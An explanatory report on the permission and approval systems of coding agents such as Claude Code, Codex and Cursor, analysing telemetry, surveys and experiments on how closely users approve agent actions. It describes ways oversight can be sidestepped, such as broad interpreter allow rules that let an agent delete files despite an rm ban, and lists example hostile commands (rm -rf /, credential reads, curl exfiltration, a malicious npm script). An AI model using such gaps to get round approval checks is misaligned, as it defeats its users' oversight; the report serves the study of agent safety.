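# How much autonomy users grant coding and computer-use agents

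## What it means to approve an agent's actions step by step

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software by acting on a computer, with a large language model choosing each action. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. A developer types in a goal, such as "fix the failing tests", and the program works on it until the model stops or the developer interrupts. The word "agent" has no agreed definition, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). For these products, it means an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next action.

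A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as editing a file, running a command or clicking a button. The model writes a request that names a tool and its inputs, and the program around the model carries out the request and returns the output to the model as text. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing a failing test: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Harder jobs take dozens of calls.

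A computer-use agent runs the same loop with different tools. It operates a browser or desktop through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or acts in a person's accounts. To move a train booking, it would take a screenshot of the railway's website, click on the booking, type a new date and press the button that charges the card. Clicks look much alike in a log of its actions, but one may open a menu and another spend money, depending on what was on the screen.

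The program sits between the model's request and the action, so it can pause and wait for a person. A permission prompt is a request to the user to allow or refuse one tool call before it runs. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows one with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; yes, and switch to automatic review; no. The second and third answers also do away with later prompts. If the user answers "no" with a comment, the model receives the comment as a reason and the work continues, while a "no" without a comment usually stops it. The program controls the check, not the model, so telling the agent in conversation that it may do something does not switch the prompt off in this setting.

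Step-by-step approval means a person approves or rejects each consequential tool call before it runs. How closely a user follows this depends mostly on settings.

### Forty calls, five arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code, and the agent makes 40 tool calls. It reads or searches project files in 22 of them, edits files in seven, and runs the tests in eight. The other three have effects outside the project folder. One downloads a package that the project lists but that isn't installed on the laptop, one deletes an old cache folder elsewhere on the disk, and one commits the fix and pushes it to the repository that the developer shares with colleagues.

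In manual approval mode, the program shows a prompt for every action that it does not already allow. An allow rule lets a class of commands run without a prompt. A sandbox restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. An automated reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Bypass mode, which other products call full access or run everything, turns off permission prompts. The counts below follow Claude Code's documented behaviour, except in the sandbox row, which follows the standard preset in Codex.

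| Arrangement | Calls that run unasked | Calls a person decides | Calls a reviewer model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| Allow rules | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Sandbox | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Automated reviewer | 29 | 0 | 11 |
| Bypass mode | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Even with manual approval, more than half of the calls run without a prompt, because reading is exempt under the rules in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The remaining 18 can come up at any point in the task, and every file edit and shell command has to wait for an answer, so the developer has to stay at the screen. When Anthropic introduced an alternative in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it wrote that a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away".

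Allow rules quickly reduce the number of prompts. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" at the first test run, Claude Code saves a rule for that command, and the other seven runs go ahead without a prompt. Approving edits for the rest of the session at the first edit removes another six prompts. The edit permission ends with the session, but the test rule still applies in future sessions in that repository, so the same job tomorrow would bring four prompts instead of five.

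Some rules allow far more than others. A rule for `npm test` covers the test command, while a rule for `python` followed by anything covers any Python program, which can do nearly anything. Even the `npm test` rule allows more than it appears to, because the command runs whatever test script the project's configuration specifies, and an agent with permission to edit the project can change that script. Users can also write rules that force a prompt or forbid a command, and in Claude Code a rule that forbids a command always overrides one that allows it.

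With a sandbox, the person approves an area in advance instead of individual commands. Under the standard Codex preset described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files outside the folder or use the network. The operating system enforces the limit. In the example, the person still gets prompts for the download, the deletion and the push, which are the three most worth reading.

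A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. According to Anthropic, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's login keys if only its file access were restricted, and could break out of the sandbox if only its network access were. Some sandboxes don't enclose the whole agent. The one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, and Anthropic advises users who want to isolate the entire program to run it inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) or something similar.

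An automated reviewer decides whether to allow each risky step, in place of the person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts calls into tiers. Reads and edits inside the project run without review because people can inspect the edits later through version control, which stores earlier copies of the code. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, which in this example means the eight test runs and the three calls that reach outside the project. Under Anthropic's published default rules, the reviewer should allow the download because the project already lists the package, and the push because it goes to the repository the agent is working in. It would probably block the deletion because the rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The agent would then receive the reason and look for another way. The developer sees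 a notice of each block, but is asked to approve actions again only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Codex and Cursor place the reviewer behind the sandbox, so it would receive about three calls instead of eleven. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* tells users to treat the reviewer as a convenience, not a security boundary. Anthropic nonetheless made automated review the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026.

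In bypass mode the developer makes a single decision, at the start. Claude Code shows a warning the first time and asks the user to accept responsibility, then skips the warning in later sessions. Rules that forbid a command still apply, and by default the program still intercepts a command that it recognises as an attempt to delete, for instance, the user's whole home directory, though it would let the agent delete an old cache folder. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments. OpenAI's "dangerous full access" setting removes the sandbox as well as the prompts.

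### Four meanings of "granting autonomy"

Saying that a user gives an agent a lot of autonomy could mean any of four things, and each needs its own measurement.

Permission given in advance is the easiest kind to see because it is recorded in a settings file or in the command that started the session. It includes allow rules, the sandbox's blanket consent and bypass mode. It can be broad or narrow, and may last for one session or for years.

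A user can also approve commands without reading them. Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for the process in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, and the software developer Simon Willison writes of "confirmation fatigue". A user who does this still formally approves each step. The log shows the same 18 approvals whether the developer considered each command or pressed the same key 18 times. A high approval rate alone cannot distinguish the two, because most commands in ordinary coding are harmless and should be approved.

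A turn is the stretch of agent work between one human input and the next stop. Anthropic uses turn length as a measure of autonomy but calls it imperfect. A turn gets shorter when a faster model does the same job or when an agent splits the work among several copies of itself, even though the user has handed over just as much. Turn length also doesn't show whether anyone was watching. A run is unattended if nobody watches it, even if someone checks the result afterwards.

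An agent's reach is the set of files, accounts and systems it can touch. Claude Code started in a project folder can run any command its user could type into the terminal, so on an ordinary laptop it can reach whatever that user has logged in to. A Codex session in OpenAI's cloud runs in an isolated container that, by default, has no internet access while the agent works. Reach largely determines how bad a mistake can get. According to Anthropic, Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the copy, but it cannot undo actions on remote databases or live services this way.

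The four can easily differ. Suppose one developer copies a project into a container with no passwords and no network connection, starts the agent in bypass mode and goes to lunch. This developer has granted as much autonomy as the product allows in permissions and time, yet the worst likely outcome is a ruined copy. A colleague keeps manual approval on, but works on a laptop with access to the company's live customer database and answers every prompt within a second. In a survey about settings, the colleague would appear more cautious.

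This holds only if the agent is actually isolated. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs inside a container with all of its own protections off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login details. Codex can also run with read-only access and never ask for approval, since almost nothing it can do would need approval.

### Whether people keep approving when they can choose

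A user could in principle authorise every consequential step an agent takes. The products have a setting for this, and the agent normally waits for an answer when it prompts the user. An older debate about whether AI could remain a tool, with humans taking each action themselves, took place before there were any users to observe. Now that there are, we can study whether people keep approving each step when they have a choice.

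Users don't always choose their own approval settings. Employers can fix them, and OpenAI (2026) describes doing so for its own staff, who may approve an action once or for a whole session but cannot run Codex without its sandbox. Users who never open the settings keep the vendor's defaults. Vendors also promote alternatives to step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Claude Code* product page presents a developer who sets the goal and reviews the result without guiding each step. This still gives the developer some control, and it may be enough for a code change that sits in a folder until someone accepts it, but it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting a folder before the review.

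Evidence on what users do comes from several sources. Product telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, can show which mode a session began in, how users answered prompts and how long turns lasted. It covers a large amount of real work, but it doesn't show whether users read the prompts they answered. Experiments can test this by slipping a dangerous command into a series of ordinary prompts and counting who approves it, as a research vendor did for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Those testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a careless approval had little consequence for them. Surveys can reach users of many products at once and ask about motives, though people may misremember their habits or make them sound better than they are. Incident reports show what an agent with a given level of access and a given setting has destroyed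 or leaked, but they rarely include the number of uneventful sessions, which is needed to calculate a rate.

The largest datasets come from the companies that sell the agents. One Anthropic study of Claude Code draws on about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, and no outside researcher can match that scale without the company's records. Organisations can measure approvals independently on a smaller scale, because Codex can export a log of every approval and refusal, marked with whether it came from the user or from a setting, to any organisation that turns the feature on. Vendors have a commercial interest in the results, so their numbers need to be read with care. Anthropic published the experiment with paid testers in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the change that the results supported.

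Anthropic acknowledges several limits to its autonomy study. The study covers only Anthropic's traffic, and Claude classified the data. On its public API, where other firms build their own agents, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but cannot group them into sessions, so a customer's staff might review every result afterward without this appearing in the data. Privacy rules also prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's classifications.

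## How many users approve actions in advance

Experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often than new users. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Full auto-approve means that no action in the session needed manual approval, either because the user started in bypass mode or because their accumulated allow rules and session-wide permissions covered every action.

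The sample covers interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the results five months later, so a user who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The top end of the curve therefore describes only very heavy users who kept using the tool. Someone who gave up after 30 sessions is counted in the 20% figure but not in the 40% figure, so some of the gap may come from cautious people leaving rather than from users becoming less cautious. Only comparing the same people at their tenth and seven-hundredth sessions would separate the two effects.

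Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily, but notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have been setting the product up the way they wanted it. The gradual slope is weak evidence about trust in any case, because the published line is a smoothed average over many people. If each user switched once to approving actions in advance, but at different times, the average would rise just as gradually as if everyone relaxed a little at a time.

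Saved rules also accumulate. When a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, the rule carries over to later sessions, so the fiftieth session in a project can bring fewer prompts than the first even if the user's attitude hasn't changed. This can't explain the whole rise, because most coding sessions involve edits, and users have to grant permission for those again in each session.

The 20% figure for newer users has a smaller problem. Sessions in which the agent only reads and explains code trigger no prompts even under manual approval, so they also count as full auto-approve unless Anthropic excluded them.

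### What users have written into their settings

In August 2026, Anthropic published June figures on the settings themselves in the post that announced automated review as the default. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had manually created an allow rule for Bash, the tool Claude Code uses to run shell commands. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

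The 62% covers very different levels of permission, including both a developer who once told the program to stop asking about `npm test` and one who switches off every prompt on every project. The other 38% of users had done neither, a sizeable minority for a product that offers "don't ask again" as one of the answers on its command prompts.

The 25% figure is the clearest evidence that some users approve nearly all actions in advance, since an agent in bypass mode asks for almost no approvals. It is a poor measure of danger, though, because it counts sessions in a sealed container the same as sessions on a laptop that holds a company's passwords.

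Some allow rules come close to bypass mode, such as `Bash(python:*)` in Claude Code. The star matches anything after `python`, so the rule lets the agent run any Python program without asking, including one written in the command itself. That program can delete a folder, send a file to a website or run any shell command.

An agent under this rule can delete a folder without permission for `rm`, the usual deletion command, by running one line of Python. Claude Code compares the start of the command with the pattern and lets it run. A rule forbidding `rm` wouldn't catch it either. `Bash(node:*)` has the same effect for JavaScript. Anthropic treats such rules as equivalent to blanket permission. When a user turns on automated review, Claude Code ignores them, because otherwise commands could skip the reviewer.

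It is unclear how many users have a rule like this, because Anthropic's figures can be read two ways. Anthropic writes that 49.5% of active users have a Bash allow rule, then says that 5% allow any shell command outright and "another 43%" have interpreter rules. If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, then 48% of active users have a rule that permits anything, which is nearly everyone with a Bash allow rule. If they are shares of the people with rules, the total is about 24% of active users.

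There is one independent count to hold against this. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories on GitHub. Each file holds the permissions for one project. The commands that these files most often let the agent run unasked included some harmless ones and some that are not:

| Permission in the file | Share of files | What the rule lets the agent do unasked |
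|---|---|---|
| `find` | 29.0% | Search for files, and run any other command on what it finds |
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `curl` | 21.3% | Download from, or send data to, any web address |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Send committed code to a remote repository |
| `python` or `python3` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `node` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Open a shell and run anything |

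Between 14.5% and 31.5% of files contain at least one of the last three rules, depending on how much the rules overlap. Anthropic's lower reading, about 24%, falls in that range and its higher one doesn't. This doesn't settle which reading is right, because a developer with ten projects has ten chances to save a Python rule, so the share of users with such a rule should exceed the share of files. UpGuard also gathered its files at least five months before Anthropic took its figures, at a time when, according to Anthropic, the share was growing quickly.

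UpGuard's sample is biased, and it is hard to estimate by how much. Developers normally keep this file out of shared repositories, so the sample consists of people who forgot to or didn't mind. People who never save a permission mostly have no such file, so the percentages describe users who have already granted something. UpGuard sells security services and describes its results with some alarm, calling the `rm` figure "shocking", but the counts are simple to reproduce.

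Its account of how broad rules come about is more useful. When a user keeps allowing similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which has to be broad enough to cover the next variation. For example, it may offer to allow `python` with any arguments, and a user in the middle of a job says yes. A settings file containing `Bash(python:*)` may therefore reflect a considered policy or a single click by a tired user months ago.

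### Why the percentages don't form a trend

The 20%, 40%, 49.5% and 62% figures measure three different quantities, so together they don't show a steady decline in manual approval. The 20% and 40%, from February, are shares of sessions. The 49.5% is the share of users who had a certain kind of rule in June, and the 62% is the share of users who had ever done one of two things.

An invented example shows how far apart these figures can be even when they describe the same behaviour. Suppose a product has 100 users. Eighty are newer users who each run 20 sessions a month and use full auto-approve in 20% of them. The other 20 are experienced users who each run 200 sessions a month and use it in 40% of them. The newer users run 1,600 sessions in total, including 320 with full auto-approve, and the experienced users run 4,000 sessions, including 1,600 with it.

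| What one might ask | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of sessions ran on full auto-approve? | 1,920 of 5,600 | 34% |
| In what share of sessions does the average user choose it? | (80 × 20% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 100 | 24% |
| What share of users have ever chosen it? | 100 of 100 | 100% |

A vendor could truthfully publish any of the three figures. The session figure is high because a fifth of the users run most of the sessions. The "ever" figure is at its maximum because even newer users had four sessions each on full auto-approve during the month.

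Growth in the number of users also changes the figures. If another 80 newcomers join and behave like the first 80, the share of sessions falls from 34% to 31% and the user average from 24% to 22%, though no one has become more careful. This is a problem for Claude Code, whose user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. Plotting auto-approval against the number of sessions a user has run, as the February study does, avoids part of this problem because it compares newcomers with newcomers.

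Even the two session figures can't be compared directly, so the difference between February's "over 40%" and June's 25% doesn't show a decline. The February study counted sessions in which nothing needed approval, for whatever reason, and split them by how experienced the user was. The June figure covers all users but counts only sessions that started in bypass mode, which is one of several ways to avoid approvals.

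Anthropic gives one rate of change, writing after its figures on allow rules that "that share" is growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It doesn't make clear whether this means all Bash rules or only the broad ones. At that rate, the 49.5% would reach 100% within about a year, so the growth has to slow. A rule also stays in the file until someone removes it, so the share includes everyone who has ever added a rule and not removed it. It would keep rising for a while even if people added rules more slowly.

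All of these figures also predate August 2026, when automated review became the default mode. Future counts of sessions without human approval will largely reflect how many people kept that default.

### Codex and Cursor

There appears to be no public count for OpenAI's Codex comparable to Anthropic's 25%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who announced automated review for Codex in April, write that users had until then chosen between the default mode and Full Access. A comparable count would show how many users chose each.

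*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of Codex, describes intensive users by how much output they generate, how complex their tasks are, whether they use saved instructions, how long their agents run and how many run at once. It doesn't include the approval setting among these measures. The closest measure is the number of agents running at once. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of OpenAI staff ran five or more Codex agents at once, while 67.4% of business-plan users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time.

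A person can hardly answer prompts from five agents one command at a time, so OpenAI's staff must have approved much of that work in advance or handed the decisions to a reviewer. OpenAI keeps its staff's agents inside the sandbox, where most commands run without a prompt anyway, so the staff could have done this without switching the protections off.

The same study found that among people on personal plans who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, fewer than 1% had used Codex. On business plans, 17.3% had. So percentages about approval settings describe a minority of users who have already decided to let an AI system act on their files.

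Cursor doesn't seem to publish the share of its users in each run mode either. Its Cursor Insights page compares groups of users by how many agents they run in parallel and which features they adopt. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats in the automated-review mode interrupt the user at least once, and that this mode is now the default for new users. New Cursor users are therefore rarely interrupted by default, whereas Claude Code users before August had to change the default to get the same.

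Cursor's users have also complained that the product changes their setting for them. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the company's forum, a user who had chosen to approve commands from a fixed list objected to a pre-ticked box on the approval card labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking Run without unticking it moves the user to automated review from then on. The reply in the thread conceded that this "isn't clear enough on consent". In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, another user thought a bug was reverting the setting every day or so. The explanation was that each press of Enter to approve a command had changed it again. If Cursor published the share of users on automated review, it would include people like these, who were trying to approve a single command.

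### Agents built on Anthropic's public API

Anthropic's February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' agents call the model. Human involvement was visible in 73% of them. The share was 87% for tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the difference. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give Claude Code more independence. Anthropic can't test the second explanation because it can't see how long a person has used an agent built by someone else.

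Claude classified each call by reading it with the surrounding instructions and conversation. When Anthropic's researchers checked a sample by hand, Claude was almost always right when it had found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For example, when an agent was screening a user's message for abuse, Claude could mistake the message for directions to the agent. The 73% is therefore an upper limit, and in at least about a quarter of calls no person was visibly taking part. If Claude made this error more often in short, simple exchanges, the true gap would be smaller than the one between 87% and 67%.

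Human involvement is a much weaker condition than approval, since a person who types a request and then watches the agent make 30 calls counts as involved without approving any of them. Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but these safeguards include restricted permissions as well as human approval. Neither figure measures the share of actions that someone approved.

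Anthropic saw the calls one at a time, so it can't say what share of agents or companies the 73% represents. An agent that makes 500 calls on one job counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes a single call, which is the same distortion that heavy users produce in the example above. A call without a human in it also doesn't mean that anyone stopped approving actions. Some agents in the sample send meeting reminders or check whether a server is running, and nobody would have approved each of those actions. Some calls probably came from tests rather than real use. The API figures show that many agents run without visible human involvement, but they are poor evidence of whether people who had the choice stopped approving actions.

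### Users who keep the prompts, and the things they won't allow

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who reached the survey's permission questions, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer a request each time, while 20.6% said they approve by default.

Most of the rest fall in between, and what they will allow depends on the action. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. 82.2% were more willing to approve a request in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had a clear boundary, such as one folder. But 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67.3% were less likely to allow something that didn't fit the task.

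Most respondents (61.7%) said they never approve access to sensitive data in advance. The figure was 58.9% for email and other personal information and 56.1% for `sudo`, the command that runs another command with administrator rights. Only 23.4% said the same of deletion, perhaps because developers can usually get a deleted file back from version control. Several interviewees let the agent do anything except run certain commands or touch certain credentials or parts of the code.

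Half of the respondents (50.5%) said they set limits before the agent starts, through configuration or written instructions. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers for *From Preventive to Reactive* and found that some also restricted an agent's permissions, without guidance from an employer or help from the tool. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is.

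People may also prefer to be asked about each action rather than write rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who could set standing rules in advance set most of them to "ask", which left the decisions until the agent acted. This seems at odds with the settings data. But the participants supervised a simulation in one sitting, and a developer who sees the same prompt for the hundredth time in a week has a stronger reason to write a rule.

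Salerno and colleagues recruited survey respondents through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, and they acknowledge that people with strong views on permissions were more likely to answer. They didn't ask which agent each respondent used, so they couldn't check whether Claude Code users differ from Codex users. Respondents could also say they would never grant `sudo` without having to act on it, since the survey recorded intentions, while Anthropic and UpGuard counted saved settings.

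Users' limits on access to sensitive data are the ones most likely to fail. An agent usually reaches sensitive data by reading a file, which is the action respondents were most willing to allow and one that Claude Code allows without asking for approval. A user who would always refuse access to sensitive data may therefore never be asked. To prevent access, the user has to keep the data where the agent can't reach it, as one interviewee did by not using these tools on anything sensitive, or write a rule that forbids access. UpGuard found rules forbidding any action in 1.1% of the files it examined.

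Refusing blanket permission doesn't guarantee much oversight either. A developer who insists on a prompt for each new command can answer "don't ask again" when the agent first tries to run a Python script, and accept the broad rule the program proposes. The agent can then do through Python most of what the developer meant to be asked about, and the developer would still truthfully be among the 22.4% in Salerno's survey.

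## What a click on "approve" is worth

A developer who refuses blanket permission and approves each action individually gives formal approval every time. The approval is effective only if the developer makes a judgement that could have been "no", which requires seeing what the command would do, knowing whether it belongs to the job, and being ready to stop it. The log doesn't distinguish formal from effective approval, so telling them apart requires looking at how the developer answered prompts that deserved a refusal, and few of those come up in an ordinary working day.

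### What the approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, it gave a figure of 97% and said this suggested that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the other 99, and this 99% approval rate is higher than either of Anthropic's figures. Real users also refuse harmless commands, for instance when the agent has misunderstood the task. The table shows four hypothetical users who each review 10,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous.

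| User | Prompts refused | Approval rate | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every dangerous command and nothing else | 100 | 99% | 0 |
| Refuses every dangerous command and 200 harmless ones | 300 | 97% | 0 |
| Refuses 300 prompts at random, without reading | 300 | 97% | about 97 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 100 |

The second and third users both match the August figure, but one stops every dangerous command and the other stops about 3% of them. Nobody can tell which one a typical user resembles unless Anthropic publishes how many prompts were dangerous and which ones users refused.

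The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Refusals fell by more than half in five months, which could be because people pay less attention or because newer models propose fewer unwanted commands. Some users also moved to automated review after March, which changed the mix of people still answering prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way.

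Claude Code also has a setting in which the agent writes a plan and asks the user to accept it before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic cites this as evidence that users scrutinise other kinds of request more closely than permission prompts. It does at least show that users are willing to say no. But a plan arrives once, in prose, when the user is already thinking about how to do the job, and the user may reject it because they prefer another design or just want a revised version. If 39% of plans and only 3% of commands needed changing, users who read both with equal care would reject them at these rates.

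The gap also looks smaller per job. Fixing the failing test in the first section's example took 18 prompts under manual approval. At a 3% refusal rate, a developer would refuse about one prompt for every two such jobs.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Unlike the logs, an experiment can include a prompt that the researchers know should get a "no". In an experiment Anthropic published in August, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a "clearly dangerous command" and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

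Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

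With this many testers, sampling error is small. The margin around 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

The table also shows that keeping both checks would have added little in this test. Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it let through. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the commands that got past the reviewer probably looked more harmless to people too.

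The post gives no count of the harmless commands that testers refused, which makes the 143 refusals harder to interpret. If testers refused ordinary prompts as often as Claude Code users do, about 3% of the time, roughly 30 of the 143 would have happened whatever the prompt contained.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A developer using manual approval with no saved rules would answer 54 prompts over three jobs like the failing test.

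Fatigue probably explains the drop, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, since someone who reads slowly or saves allow rules sees fewer prompts in the same time. Planting the command at a random point would deal with part of this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. If everyone had refused at the early rate, around 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have approved.

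Some testers may have brought the habit with them. Salerno and colleagues summarise research on phones and browsers that predates coding agents. Studies of Android permissions, the requests that let an app use things like contacts or location, found that users paid limited attention to them and often didn't understand them. Studies of browser warnings found that people respond differently depending on how a warning is presented, and that they pay less attention to it after seeing it many times, which researchers call habituation. Someone who has dismissed a hundred harmless warnings learns to expect the next one to be harmless too, without having to decide that warnings are worthless.

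An agent's permission prompt is also harder to judge than a phone's. A phone app asks for a known resource, such as the camera, but a coding agent asks to run a command the model has just written, so the user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding from automation research that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else. Most developers who use an agent to save time are in that position.

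### Doubts about the experiment

Anthropic's commercial interest in the result doesn't make it wrong, but it makes the choices that outsiders can't inspect more important. The choice of commands matters most because it affects both percentages. Anthropic's reviewer looks for the kinds of action that Anthropic considers dangerous. If the planted commands were drawn from those same kinds, the reviewer had an advantage over the testers that it wouldn't have against an unfamiliar threat.

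Some testers may have judged, correctly, that approving the deletion of a folder didn't matter, because the environment was throwaway and nothing of their own was at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would alone at work. There is no good way to tell which effect was larger.

It isn't clear how much the testers knew about commands either. The post's text describes them as professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison reproduces, calls them "paid developers". A professional tester who seldom uses a terminal could read a dangerous command carefully and not recognise the danger. Willison nonetheless accepts the main finding. His reservations are about Anthropic's separate claims on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

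The most serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't show the command. A "clearly dangerous command" could be one that erases the disk, which many developers would recognise at a glance, or a long line that sends a login key to an unfamiliar web address.

Whether the automated reviewer is an improvement may depend on how carefully the user would otherwise check each action. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment compared it with ordinary paid testers, who refused one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic still recommended in August that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

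### Why the wording of the command matters

A browser game gives some idea of how much the missing text could matter. Players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are malicious. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player approved one threat in three.

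| Type of threat | Example | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending out data or running unknown code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

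Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. Like `npm test`, this command runs a script stored in the project. In the game, the script sent data to an outside address, and the agent's log showed the script's full text just above the prompt. Across three commands of this type, players approved 52.5% of requests, compared with 28.4% for the other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

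Players also blocked safe commands, including `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files that the next build will recreate. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. The rest caught every threat partly by refusing almost everything. Another 7% of players approved every prompt.

These players chose to play, many of them probably after seeing the game on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The game's author points out that they faced artificial time pressure and a far higher rate of attack than any real project does. They differ from Anthropic's testers in too many ways for a direct comparison. Still, the players, who were looking for threats, refused about two in three, while the testers, who weren't looking, refused about one in seven. Some of that difference must come from whether people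 were looking. But even the players refused commands like `npm run analyze` only about a third of the time, so if the planted commands were of that kind, attention alone would not have brought the testers close to 89%.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than any other common format. File edits come with a view of the lines that will change, and plans come with an explanation. This difference may be another reason why users reject so many more plans than commands.

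*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that didn't let the user judge the action. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like part of an ordinary installation but runs anything the script contains. A user can read every word of such a prompt and still not know what they are approving. They could find out by opening the script, but few people will check scripts many times a day. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often such prompts cause trouble.

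### What users say about their own reading

Users describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions from Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them, alongside the fifth who approve by default. The answers overlap because some people read certain requests and skim others. Many look at only one part of a request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% concentrating on the command or the title.

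The answers also depend on the question. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions in general, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. About a third (33.6%) said they had grown less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher because people were judging themselves. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. Another became more careful after reading horror stories about agents.

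If Anthropic's testers had resembled these respondents, and if only the careful readers refused dangerous commands, they would have refused about 28% of them (13.6 divided by 47.7). So either careful reading catches much less than people assume, or fewer people read carefully than report doing so. But the two groups differ. The survey asked practitioners about their own work, where mistakes have consequences for them, so some probably take more care than a tester would. Nobody has measured how much more, because that would mean planting dangerous-looking commands in developers' real projects.

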